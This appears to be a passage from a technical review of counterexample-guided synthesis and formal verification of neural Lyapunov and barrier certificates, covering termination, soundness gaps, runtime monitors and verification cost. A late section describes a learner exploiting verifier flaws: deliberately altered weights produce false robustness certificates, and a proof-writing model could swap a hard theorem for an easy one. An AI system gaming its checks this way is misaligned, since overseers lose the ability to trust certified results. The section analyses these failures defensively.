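An unlucky learner might never finish even that example. At a state (x, 1), V falls only if c is greater than 3x − x². Suppose the learner starts with c = 1 and the verifier returns (0.5, 1), where c must exceed 1.25. The learner raises c a little past this limit, to 1.5. The verifier then returns a state near (0.71, 1), where c must exceed 1.625, and the learner raises c to 1.75. If this continues, c takes the values 1.875, 1.9375 and so on, halving its distance to 2 each time but never reaching 2, let alone 2.25. The loop never ends, even though every counterexample is genuine and the learner satisfies all of them.

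Either the verifier or the learner could prevent this. If the verifier looked for the worst violation on the line y = 1, it would return (1.5, 1) in the first round and the learner would have the exact limit. If the learner always moved at least 0.1 past the limit, it would get from 1 to beyond 2.25 within 13 rounds. *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems* (2023) uses the second kind of argument for systems whose equations are only partly known. In that paper, each new counterexample must lie some distance outside the set that the earlier ones cover, and the loop ends after finitely many rounds.

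A learner that trains a neural network can also repeat mistakes it had already fixed. In the creeping example, c rises every time, so the learner never returns to a value the verifier has refused. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) notes that some learners require every new candidate to satisfy all their samples, while others only add violations to a loss. Gradient descent on a loss can fix the newest counterexample but undo the fix for an old one. The next candidate may then fail where an earlier one passed, and the loop can keep cycling through the same failures.

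*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a loop that trains until the loss is zero before each check, so that every candidate fits all the samples. This keeps the learner from returning to a candidate the verifier has already rejected, but the loop could still continue indefinitely with only small changes between candidates. Training may also never get the loss to zero.

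Creeping does happen in practice. Abate and colleagues found that when they added only one or two counterexamples at a time, the network often overfitted to them, and the verifier then returned a long series of nearby counterexamples. They therefore add 20 random points from the neighbourhood of each counterexample, but they still stop the loop after 100 rounds.

These loops do better in practice than in theory. Abate calls it unintuitive to pair an imprecise learner with a formal verifier, but reports that the pairing works on many different problems. Edwards and colleagues say their procedure consistently ends in success on their tests.

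### Putting a limit on the number of rounds

The loop is certain to end if every counterexample rules out a fixed share of the remaining candidates. Suppose the learner knows that c lies between 0 and 4 and always proposes the middle of the remaining range, starting with 2. Any counterexample to c = 2, however weak, also rules out every smaller value, so it eliminates at least half the range. The next proposal is 3 or slightly more, which works.

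Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, extend this idea to many coefficients. A *control Lyapunov function* is a function V for a system that has no fixed controller yet. At every state except the resting point, some available control input must make V fall. They write it as

V(x) = c₁g₁(x) + … + cᵣgᵣ(x),

where the functions g are fixed in advance and the learner chooses the r coefficients. One of their examples is a cart on a spring that steadies itself by swinging a weighted arm. It has four state variables, and V has ten coefficients.

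Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner proposes the coefficients at the centre of the region that is still possible.
2. The verifier returns a state x where this V fails.
3. The demonstrator, an existing controller, supplies a control input u for that state.
4. The learner requires V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x, u) < 0 from now on.

With x and u fixed, both requirements are linear inequalities in the coefficients. Each one cuts the region with a flat plane, so the region has no holes or dents. Without the demonstrator, the requirement would be only that *some* input makes V fall, and the region could have both. A bad demonstrator can make the search fail, but it can't lead to a false certificate.

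The failed candidate is outside the new region, and the region has no dents, so some plane through the candidate has the whole new region on one side. Because the candidate was at the centre of the old region, the plane removes a substantial part of it. If the learner had proposed a point near a corner, the plane might have removed only a sliver, as happens when c creeps.

For the centre, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. A known theorem then says that each round leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume. If the coefficients start between −Δ and Δ, the volume is at most (2Δ)ʳ, and the learner gives up when it falls below (2δ)ʳ for some small δ. The number of rounds is therefore at most

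r·log(Δ/δ) / −log(1 − 1/r),

which grows roughly as r². They get a better bound by tracking the ellipsoid, whose volume shrinks to at most 8/9 in each round. The learner gives up when the ellipsoid is smaller than a ball of radius δ, and the limit becomes

r·log(Δ/δ) / log(9/8).

If Δ is 10,000 times δ, the two limits are about 870 and 780 rounds for ten coefficients, and about 92,000 and 7,800 rounds for a hundred.

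If the learner gives up under the second rule, no V of this form fits the demonstrator robustly enough to keep fitting when its coefficients change by up to δ. A different demonstrator or different functions g might succeed.

The verifier can speed up the loop by returning the state where V fails by the widest margin. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan could not prove a better bound for this method, but it significantly reduced the number of rounds in their tests.

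None of this carries over to neural networks, because their conditions are not linear in the weights. In the network from the early experiments, V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)², the weights (1, 0, 0, 1) give x² + y², and so do (0, 1, 1, 0), which swap the two neurons. Their midpoint, (½, ½, ½, ½), gives ½(x + y)², which is zero at (1, −1). Since the midpoint of two good candidates can be bad, proposing the centre no longer guarantees anything.

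### Learning from failed proofs

A verifier sometimes rejects a candidate without finding a counterexample. If a solver runs out of time, the learner receives only the result that this candidate did not pass. It can train again or try a simpler formula, but it has no information about which other candidates would fail.

Some incomplete verifiers return more than that. To save time, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan check candidates with a method that treats each product of state variables as a separate number. It may report a failure at x = 0 and x² = 1, which no state can satisfy. The learner can still use this answer, because V remains linear in the coefficients when such numbers replace the products. The loop still ends, though it may reject some valid functions.

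Neider and colleagues do something similar for programs whose correctness no algorithm can decide in general. Their verifier translates each question into a simpler logic that a solver can decide. If the proof fails there, the solver returns a case that may be impossible in the real program. The verifier uses this case to identify which of the given statements it could not prove, and the learner then avoids every candidate that would need the same failed step.

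One example is a program that takes a list A containing the numbers from 0 to N − 1 in some order and builds the inverse list B. The learner proposes, correctly, that A[B[x]] = x for every x in the range when the program ends. The verifier can't prove this, so the learner drops the true statement and tries a version that adds the condition "if inImage(x)", where inImage is a function that always returns "true". The two versions mean the same thing, but the verifier can prove the second because the mention of inImage leads the solver to use the right fact about A.

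The method requires a verifier that, if it can't prove a claim, also can't prove any stronger claim. Its feedback then never rules out a candidate it could have proved. A learner that follows all the feedback never repeats a candidate, so if there are finitely many, it will reach a provable one if one exists. Neider and colleagues tested the method on 82 routines for handling lists and trees, and it found what was needed to prove every routine. They warn that a solver that just stops at a time limit is not suitable.

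### The difference from adversarial training

Adversarial training, a common way to make neural networks more robust, looks much like CEGIS. An attack program searches for inputs that the network gets wrong, and the developers train the network on them and attack again. Unlike an exhaustive verifier in CEGIS, though, the attack program can miss such inputs, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exist.

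Jha and Seshia distinguish two types of query. A *correctness query* always returns a counterexample if the candidate is wrong, so a response without one proves the candidate correct. With a *counterexample query*, the oracle may fail to find a counterexample that exists. Attack programs normally answer the second type, so the network may still be wrong when they find nothing.

In the linear example with c = 2.2499999, a state picked at random from a disc around the origin has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of lying in the thin wedge where V rises. An attack that tried 1,000 random states would miss the wedge about 94% of the time. Z3 would not return "unsat" for this candidate however thin the wedge was. A gradient-based search would find the wedge easily here, but in a large network it can get stuck far from any failure.

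A loop called CEGIS may use either type of question. Jha and Seshia define CEGIS with the weaker type because some published loops have verifiers that can find real counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. When such a loop stops, its result is no more proven correct than a network that has withstood an attack.

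## What has to be true for "verified" to mean safe

When an exhaustive verifier accepts a certificate, the makers of a machine want to conclude that it is safe to run. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The theorem behind the certificate covers the claim they want to make.
2. The certificate really meets its conditions, as the verifier's answer implies.
3. The system model matches the real machine closely enough.
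4. The specification describes what people actually want.

A "verified" machine can fail if any one of these is false.

### What the theorem covers

Even if a verifier confirms the Lyapunov conditions at every state in a box, a trajectory that starts in the box can leave it. The earlier system dx/dt = −x + 3y, dy/dt = −y, with its certificate V = x² + 3y², meets the conditions everywhere in the box where x and y are between −1 and 1. But from the corner (1, 1), where dx/dt is 2, the trajectory leaves the box immediately and reaches x = 1.54 before it turns back.

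V falls along this whole trajectory, as it should. But a falling V only keeps the system among the states where V is no higher than at the start. V is 4 at the corner, and the states where V is at most 4 extend to x = 2.

A guarantee requires a set of this kind that fits inside the box. The largest is the ellipse where V is at most 1, which covers about 45% of the box. A trajectory that starts in the ellipse can't leave it without V rising, so it stays where the verifier has checked the conditions. The check guarantees nothing for trajectories that start elsewhere in the box. The trajectory from (1, 1) does come back, but only because the same equations hold outside the box. If there were a wall at x = 1.2, the system would hit it.

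Edwards and colleagues point out that a Lyapunov function alone proves only that some *region of attraction* exists, meaning a set of starting states from which the system settles to rest. It does not show the region's size or shape.

The certified region can be a tiny part of the region the verifier checked. The earlier example dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y has the certificate V = x² + 2,500y² in a disc of radius 100. The certified region is the largest ellipse of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the disc. It reaches 100 along the x-axis but only 2 along the y-axis, so it covers 2% of the disc. From (50, 80), which is in the disc but outside the ellipse, x grows to about 10³⁴ before it starts to shrink. The system eventually returns to rest in the equations, but no real machine would follow them to values that large.

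Abate and colleagues nevertheless describe a system with such a certificate as stable within the region they checked. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses similar wording for a new verifier. In both cases, the conditions support the claim only for a set like the ellipse.

Systems that move in discrete steps can also jump over the edge of the box. Suppose a step takes the state from x = 0.5, where V is 0.25, to x = 1.5. Nobody trained V outside the box, so it might be only 0.1 there. V has fallen, as the condition requires, but the system has left the box. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found that several earlier methods had overlooked this and accepted every state in the box where V was below its lowest value on the edge.

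Yang and colleagues instead have the verifier confirm that the next state is also in the box. This can also enlarge the certified region. If each step brings the state a tenth of the way towards the centre, their method can certify a whole square box, while the older rule with V = x² + y² certifies only the circle inside it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses the lowest value of V in a shell around the box, which works if no step can jump across the shell.

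Researchers have reported other mistakes of this kind. A footnote in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) mentions a correction to the bounds used to derive ellipsoidal regions of attraction. *Learning Maximal Regions of Attraction on Compact Sets using Taylor Lyapunov Networks* (2024) criticises a method that trains on a bounded set but relies on theorems about the whole space.

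Barrier certificates have a similar limit. The safety claims of Cao and colleagues cover a trajectory only while it stays in the region they checked. Defining everything outside that region as unsafe in the specification can remove this limit.

### Whether the verifier's answer is right

Some SMT solvers, such as dReal, work with a small tolerance δ. When such a solver searches for a state where dV/dt is zero or more, "unsat" still means that no such state exists. But "δ-sat" means only that dV/dt is above −δ at some state, and V may still be falling there.

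Every Lyapunov function has such states, because V stops falling at the resting point and falls very slowly nearby. In the example, dV/dt is −0.0008 at (0.02, 0), so a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 may return "δ-sat" even though the certificate is correct. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes the same difficulty in terms of intervals. Near the resting point, the solver's interval for dV/dt contains zero, so the solver can't confirm a strict decrease.

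The usual workaround is to leave a small area around the resting point unchecked. Cao and colleagues list a published check of an inverted pendulum that covered states up to a distance of 4 from upright but skipped those within 0.4. A motionless pendulum leaning at 20 degrees falls in the unchecked area. The proof can show that the pendulum gets close to upright, but not that it stays there or comes to rest. Abate and colleagues call this weaker property "practical" stability.

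Yarbrough and colleagues reduced the hole to a radius of 10⁻⁶, 100 to 10,000 times smaller than in competing verifiers. Their certificate V is a network made of flat pieces. Its gradient is constant on each piece, so the verifier only has to bound the dynamics.

The shape of the hole also matters, because a trajectory can enter a rectangular hole and come out somewhere else. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) instead leaves out the states where V is below some small value. V decreases along trajectories just outside this hole, so a trajectory that enters it stays in.

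A separate proof can close the hole completely. In the example, V falls at a rate of at least 0.39r² at a distance r from the resting point. Suppose the dynamics also had nonlinear terms that could raise V at a rate of up to 4r³. The fall would still be larger for any r below 0.09, so this argument would cover the inner disc and the solver would need to check only the states outside it. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) splits the proof this way, and can use exact fractions for the inner part to avoid rounding errors.

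Another shortcut is to replace sines and cosines, which Z3 can't handle, with the first few terms of a Taylor series, as some researchers have done. For a pendulum at an angle θ from upright, gravity's pull is proportional to sin θ, and the substitute might be θ − θ³/6. The two are nearly equal for small angles. At 3 radians, when the pendulum hangs almost straight down, sin θ is 0.14 but the substitute is −1.5. The substitute has the wrong sign, so the solver would be checking a model in which gravity pushes the pendulum back towards upright.

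This becomes sound if the condition includes a bound on the error, here |θ|⁵/120. Cao and colleagues instead restored the exact conditions, and some certificates that earlier tools had accepted did not pass.

Another problem is that rounding can make the same neural network give slightly different outputs on different computers. A computer that keeps only three significant digits calculates (1000 + 1) − 1000 as 0 but (1000 − 1000) + 1 as 1. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of operations still affects the result, and that order depends on the hardware and software.

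Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they prove facts about an ideal network that calculates exactly. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these proofs can fail for deployed networks. They built networks whose behaviour changed with the computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed some of the changes. They expect a verifier for deployed networks to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations.

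The alternative is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that tools for this do not scale well to large networks.

Rounding can make a certificate false even when nobody has tampered with the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a program that certifies that no small change to an image will change how a network classifies it. The program calculates exactly, and its developers had formally verified it. Murray still found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. A search of the test images found none for changes of the size people normally ask about, 0.14 to 0.3. Those certificates held up because the networks' rounding errors were tiny, but the program never checks rounding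 errors.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, and competitions between them have exposed wrong verdicts.

### Whether the model matches the machine

Abate describes a certificate as showing that the specification holds "on the model". Suppose engineers measured the 3 in dx/dt = −x + 3y, and its true value is k. Then

dV/dt = −2x² + 2kxy − 6y².

If k is positive, it must be below √12, about 3.46, for this to be negative at every state except the resting point. The proof therefore holds with a 15% error in the measurement but not with a 16% error. With k = 4, V rises at the state (2, 1).

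The real system comes to rest for any value of k, so in this case only the proof fails. Other errors are more serious. For example, if the second equation is really dy/dt = 0.1y, y grows forever. V is still a valid certificate for the model, but the model does not describe the real system.

The learner can allow for some model error in advance, but the more it allows for, the smaller the certified region. The certificate V = x² + c·y² works for any positive k below 2√c, so c = 10 allows k up to 6.3. The largest ellipse that fits in the box then covers only 25% of it, compared with 45% for c = 3.

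The same approach works for errors that don't come from a single constant. If the true velocity differs from the model's by at most e, dV/dt can be higher than calculated by up to e times the length of V's gradient, so the verifier can require V to fall faster than this. In the example with c = 3, the gradient's length is at most 6r, so the requirement is met wherever r is above about 15e. If e is 0.01, the guarantee holds only at distances above about 0.15 from the resting point. A better solver can't extend it all the way to the resting point, because the limit comes from not knowing the machine well enough.

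Someone still has to find e. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) uses a neural network as the system model and measures its largest error on a grid of states. Because the error could be larger between grid points, the method adds half the diagonal of a grid cell times the sum of two Lipschitz constants, one for the network and one for the real dynamics. If the largest measured error is 0.01, both constants are 2 and the diagonal is 0.01, the total is 0.03. But the constant for the real dynamics is an assumption, and a machine that suddenly sticks or slips between two grid points can violate it.

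Supermartingale certificates also depend on a model of the noise. Suppose V falls by 0.1 on a calm step and rises by 0.5 in a gust, and in the model, gusts come on 10% of steps. V then falls by 0.04 on average. If the true rate is 20%, V rises by 0.02 on average, and the certificate no longer guarantees the stated probability of safety. The method also assumes that each disturbance is independent of the one before, but a real gust may last for many steps.

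### Checking certificates while the machine runs

Another approach is to check the certificate during operation, starting from the machine's actual state. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) built a monitor that does this for barrier certificates. They mainly wanted to avoid checking the whole state space, which takes too long for large networks.

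At each step, the monitor works as follows:

1. It reads the current state.
2. It uses the system model and the limits on the control input to calculate a region that contains every state the machine could reach within a set time. It doesn't need to know how the controller works.
3. If the region contains no unsafe state, the machine carries on.
4. If it does contain one, the monitor checks the barrier conditions on the part of the barrier's boundary inside the region. If they fail, it gives a warning, and a backup controller can take over.

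The barrier is a network made of flat pieces, so each check involves only linear inequalities.

The monitor has to check far enough ahead to allow for its own delay. Suppose it reads the state every ε seconds and the backup controller needs h seconds to act. Each check then covers the next 2ε + h seconds, which allows up to ε for the check itself, another ε until the next result is ready, and h for the backup. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every check finishes within ε seconds, a positive result guarantees that the conditions hold along the machine's path for at least the next h seconds.

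The test case for the monitor was a simulated satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and a control decision every 0.1 seconds. Ordinary verification confirmed two small barrier networks in 50 and 253 seconds, and the monitor gave no warnings for either in 323 runs. Ordinary verification produced no answer for an eight-layer network after two hours, and a 16-layer network turned out to be invalid. The monitor found violations in both. For the 16-layer network, it gave warnings in 5 of 323 runs with a 40-step lookahead and in 181 with a 200-step lookahead. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds.

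But the proof requires every check to finish on time, and an average can't show that. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified region, where a backup controller may also have too little time to prevent an accident.

The monitor also relies on the system model to predict where the machine can go. It restarts the prediction from the machine's real state at every step, so small errors don't build up over a run. But if the model leaves out something important, such as a stuck thruster, the machine may move outside the predicted region without a warning.

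### Whether the specification says what people want

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small car on a race track as an example. The specification requires the car to stay on the track, keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second, and turn no faster than 60 degrees per second.

A car that drives at the minimum speed and turns at the maximum rate completes a circle about 19 centimetres across every six seconds. If the track is wide enough, the car can circle like this forever and still meet the specification. It can also meet the specification while driving round the track the wrong way. But it breaks the specification if it stops for someone who has walked onto the track, because it has to keep to the minimum speed.

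None of this matters in a benchmark, and Wang and colleagues measure the car's progress separately from its safety. But the verifier tests candidates against the specification, so it can't reveal such gaps, and the circling car would never produce a counterexample.

Wang and colleagues also describe a less obvious case. A *safety filter* is a program that overrides a controller's commands when they would put the machine in danger. Some filters step in only at the edge of the safe region. If the controller keeps steering a car back towards that edge, control can switch rapidly between the filter and the controller, making the car move erratically. The proof still holds because the car never leaves the safe region, but passengers would find the ride unacceptable.

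Designers can add requirements as they discover these problems. A reach-avoid specification with the finish line as its target would rule out the endless circles. But designers can only add the requirements they think of, and thinking of the right ones is much harder for general AI systems than for a car on a track.

### Why the learner is missing from the list

None of the four premises requires the learner to be honest or skilled, so if they hold, a certificate from a malicious learner is as good as one from a careful engineer.

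The learner must not be able to change what the verifier checks. In Cao and colleagues' system, the language model that writes Lean proofs can't alter the definitions, assumptions or theorem. Otherwise it could replace a difficult claim with an easy one and prove that instead. When a learner trains the controller together with the certificate, the verifier has to check the final controller, and the engineers have to install exactly that one.

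The learner also matters if the verifier has a flaw. In a second experiment, Murray deliberately exploited a flaw that had been harmless in practice, altering the weights of the three image networks to make their rounding errors much larger. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifying program could not detect the alteration. At the normal sizes of change, Murray then showed that 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates for the three networks were false. The true shares may be higher, because the search was not exhaustive.

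Murray chose those weights deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would find them. But a learner can exploit a flaw without intending to, because the loop keeps going until the verifier accepts something. Suppose a verifier accepts one bad candidate in a thousand, independently each time. If the learner proposes 1,000 bad candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

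Counterexamples can add to the problem because the learner uses them to correct the errors the verifier finds, so the errors that remain tend to be those the verifier misses. For instance, if the verifier doesn't check a region around the resting point, it never returns a counterexample from that region, and the final V may rise there.

So when the verifier is imperfect, a learner that searches harder can make an accepted candidate less trustworthy. Murray fixed the verifier by adding a bound on the network's rounding errors to its test. The new version rejects every certificate that the searches had shown to be false. It also rejects some true ones, but the loss was small for every network except one.

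## How checking costs grow with the size of the system

A verifier that covers every state leaves no unchecked region for the learner to exploit, but this can take far more computing than training does. The learner can stop after a few hundred or a few million samples, and if it stops too early, the loop just runs another round. The verifier has to account for every state in the region, so it usually limits which systems the loop can handle.

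### Counting grid points

The growth is clearest in the grid check for systems with randomness, which requires a grid point within distance τ of every state. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate.

Suppose the region is a cube with sides of length 1, τ is 0.01, and each grid point sits at the centre of a small cell. With n state variables, a corner of a cell is half a cell's width from the centre in each coordinate, which adds up to a distance of n/2 times the width. The cells can therefore be at most 0.02/n wide, which makes 50n cells along each side and (50n)ⁿ in total.

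| State variables | Cells per side | Grid points | Time at a million points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 150 | 3.4 million | 3.4 seconds |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes |
| 5 | 250 | 10¹² | 11 days |
| 6 | 300 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 23 years |

A steeper certificate requires more points because it needs a smaller τ. Halving τ multiplies the number of points by 4 with two variables and by 64 with six.

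A verifier can save a lot of work by using large cells where the certificate holds by a wide margin. But some networks are slow to check with any known method.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Verifying networks with ReLU units is at least as hard as *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where the clauses look like "a or b or not c".

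Such a list is easy to turn into a network, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) is then 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true, so adding up one such unit per clause counts the false clauses. A second total adds up ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) over the inputs, to detect values between 0 and 1, which are not allowed. This expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both totals zero is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. If a verifier proves that no such input exists, the problem has no solution.

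A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. That is impossible unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

A checking problem that is hard in the worst case may not be hard in every instance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and reports that four tools solved all of them.

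In complexity theory, a "certificate" is evidence that anyone can check quickly, such as a solution to a 3-SAT problem. Wang and colleagues warn that a certificate in control theory is not necessarily quick to check. A counterexample to a neural certificate can be checked quickly, but a proof that none exists may take a very long time to find.

### Bounding instead of solving

Much of the recent progress comes from verifiers that bound a function instead of solving for its exact behaviour. In the linear example with c = 3, V falls wherever x² − 3xy + 3y² is positive. On the line y = 1, this expression is x² − 3x + 3. Suppose the verifier has to prove that it is positive for every x from 0 to 3.

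With interval arithmetic, x² is at least 0 and −3x is at least −9, so the total is at least −6, which is too low to prove that the function stays above zero. The verifier can split the range in half, check each half, and keep halving any piece that fails. This method, called *branch and bound*, succeeds here with ten pieces. The widest covers a quarter of the range, and the narrowest are near the middle, where the function comes closest to zero.

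*Linear bound propagation* does better because it keeps track of x. The curve x² never falls below its tangent at x = 1.5, which is 3x − 2.25. Replacing x² with this line gives

(3x − 2.25) − 3x + 3 = 0.75.

The terms in x cancel, so the function is at least 0.75 everywhere and the verifier doesn't need to split the range at all.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two ideas. The tool treats the certificate, the controller and the dynamics as one long calculation. It bounds each nonlinear step by a line above and a line below, and combines these into a single linear lower bound for the whole condition. A linear function on a box is lowest at a corner, so its minimum is easy to find. If that minimum is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the tool splits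 the box. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, whereas SMT solvers make little use of one.

The choice of lines affects how tight the bounds are. For the tiny network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gave a range of −0.5 to 1. On this interval, the first term equals x and the second lies between the lines x − 0.5 and x/2. The output is therefore at least x/2, which is never negative, and at most 0.5, which gives the exact range of 0 to 0.5. If the verifier had used the flat line at zero as the lower line for the second term, which is also valid, the upper limit would have been 1. The α in the tool's name refers to its search for the best slopes.

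The β refers to a different way of splitting, by the sign of a ReLU unit's input. If the sign stays the same throughout a box, the unit is linear there and needs no approximation. If the sign can change, the unit is undecided, and the verifier can treat the positive and negative cases separately. With k undecided units there may be 2ᵏ cases, and this exponential growth reflects the hardness of 3-SAT.

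Checking a barrier certificate requires bounds on ∇B(x)·f(x), and α,β-CROWN can compute the derivatives as part of the same calculation. The condition on this quantity applies only where B is zero, so the verifier can skip every box on which its bounds show that B is not zero. On the six-dimensional grid with 300 cells per side, a flat boundary parallel to one face passes through 300⁵ cells, which is 1/300 of the total but still more than two trillion.

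Lyapunov conditions have no margin at the resting point, so a verifier could split boxes there forever. Sample code by Li and colleagues avoids this by requiring only that the next value of the Lyapunov function V be below 0.9V + 10⁻⁶. V must then fall wherever it is above 10⁻⁵. Below that, V may rise, but not past 10⁻⁵.

### Training networks that are easy to check

Two networks can compute the same function but take very different amounts of work to verify. For x between 0 and 1, the unit ReLU(x) gives x and is never undecided. The formula ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5 also gives x, but both its units are undecided. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a program called Relusplitter that rewrites networks in a similar way, to give verifiers harder tests without changing the answers.

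The bounds in α,β-CROWN are differentiable, so a learner can use gradient descent to adjust the network and improve them. The loss then penalises a candidate if the bound fails to prove the condition in a box, even if the condition holds at every sample there. Researchers call this *certified training*. It extends the idea behind the Lipschitz penalty and the margin τ·K.

Certified training has not removed the bottleneck. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used this training to produce six image classifiers, then used α,β-CROWN to check whether small changes to each of 10,000 test images could alter the classification. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks produced no answer.

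The results for one image set, CIFAR-10, show how the difficulty varies:

| Largest change to a pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For the smaller changes, the wide network was more accurate but had fewer certified images. The verifier's failure to answer may explain this, since the wide network's extra unanswered questions outnumber its missing certificates. For the larger changes, the verifier left far fewer questions unanswered, though the networks were much less accurate. Misclassified images explain part of this drop because they need no proof. But even among images the standard network classified correctly, the verifier left about 2% unanswered, compared with 8% for the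 smaller changes.

A classifier loses accuracy if training makes it too simple. A certificate only has to be valid, so its learner has more freedom to choose a simple one. The controller can't be simplified as freely because it still has to steer the machine well.

### Splitting the system into parts

If a six-variable system consists of two independent three-variable systems, the verifier can check them separately, which reduces the grid from 7 × 10¹⁴ points to about 7 million. Wang and colleagues write that such decomposition and simplified models can extend classical methods to more variables but require extra design work. For systems with many variables they prefer learned certificates, but these still need a verifier to count as proof.

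Parts of real systems usually affect each other. For example, y affects x in the system dx/dt = −x + 3y, dy/dt = −y. If both variables start between −1 and 1, two checks can bound them, and each check involves only one variable. The first proves that y stays between −1 and 1. The second treats y as an unknown disturbance within that range and proves that x stays between −3 and 3.

x never goes beyond 1.54, because y shrinks while it pushes x. A wall at x = 2 would therefore be safe, but the two separate checks can't prove it because they lose the information about how x and y change together.

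### Neural invariants for hardware

Computer chips have enormous state spaces, since a single 64-bit register has about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible values. They are still a good case for learned certificates because a chip has an exact model and engineers have spent decades improving solvers for questions about bits.

In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues run a CEGIS loop on hardware designs to prove safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) and *liveness* properties (something good eventually happens). In one example, a counter starts at 0 and goes up by one at each clock tick, and a signal must stay on until the counter reaches 60.

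A small automaton runs alongside the design and watches for violations. It has alarm states, and a violation would make it visit them infinitely often. The certificate is a network V with whole-number values, together with a threshold κ:

- V ≤ κ at every starting state,
- from any state where V ≤ κ, V does not rise at the next tick,
- if that state is an alarm state, V falls by at least 1.

The threshold works like a barrier, since the system can't get from below κ to above it. The falling values work like a Lyapunov function. V has a lowest value and can fall only finitely often, so the alarm can't go off forever. For the counter, V can start at 61 and drop by one at each tick until it reaches 1.

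The checker looks for a single tick that breaks one of these conditions. It doesn't have to follow the design through long runs, even if the good event is thousands of ticks away. The learner uses an optimiser to find weights that fit all the counterexamples so far. If no such weights exist, it enlarges the network and tries again, up to a preset limit.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared their method with leading model checkers on a suite of 634 tasks. On pure liveness tasks, it was faster than the fastest model checker in 66% of cases and at least 1,000 times faster in 11%. On tasks that combined safety and liveness, it was faster in 61% of cases and at least 10,000 times faster in 27%. It had no advantage on pure safety tasks, most of which every method finished within a second.

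### The verification competitions

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers for neural networks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each tool receives a network, a specification and a time limit, and the tools run on rented machines of equal cost. A tool can report that the specification holds, return a counterexample, or give no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample.

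Under these rules, a tool gains points on average by answering if it has more than a 94% chance of being right. A tool that is wrong once in twenty answers would still gain points, so a good score is not evidence of soundness.

One benchmark, cersyve, consists of safety certificates for control systems. Its designers describe nine tasks with two to six state variables. Each network contains the certificate, the controller and the dynamics, and has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each network's conditions must hold throughout a bounded state space. In 2026 the organisers scored 12 networks, with an average time limit of about a minute and a half. Six met their conditions and six did not.

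*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the previous year's results, which also split six to six. Each entry below gives proofs, counterexamples and penalties, in that order.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6, 6, 0 | 6, 6, 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4, 6, 0 | 6, 6, 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 6, 6, 0 |
| PyRAT | 2, 6, 0 | 5, 6, 0 |
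| CORA | 6, 5, 1 | 5, 6, 0 |
| ACT | – | 3, 6, 0 |
| NNV | 0, 3, 0 | 1, 4, 0 |
| SobolBox | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 6, 0 |
| n2v | – | 0, 6, 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 0, 6, 0 |
| nnenum | – | 0, 3, 1 |
| Agate | – | 0, 0, 6 |

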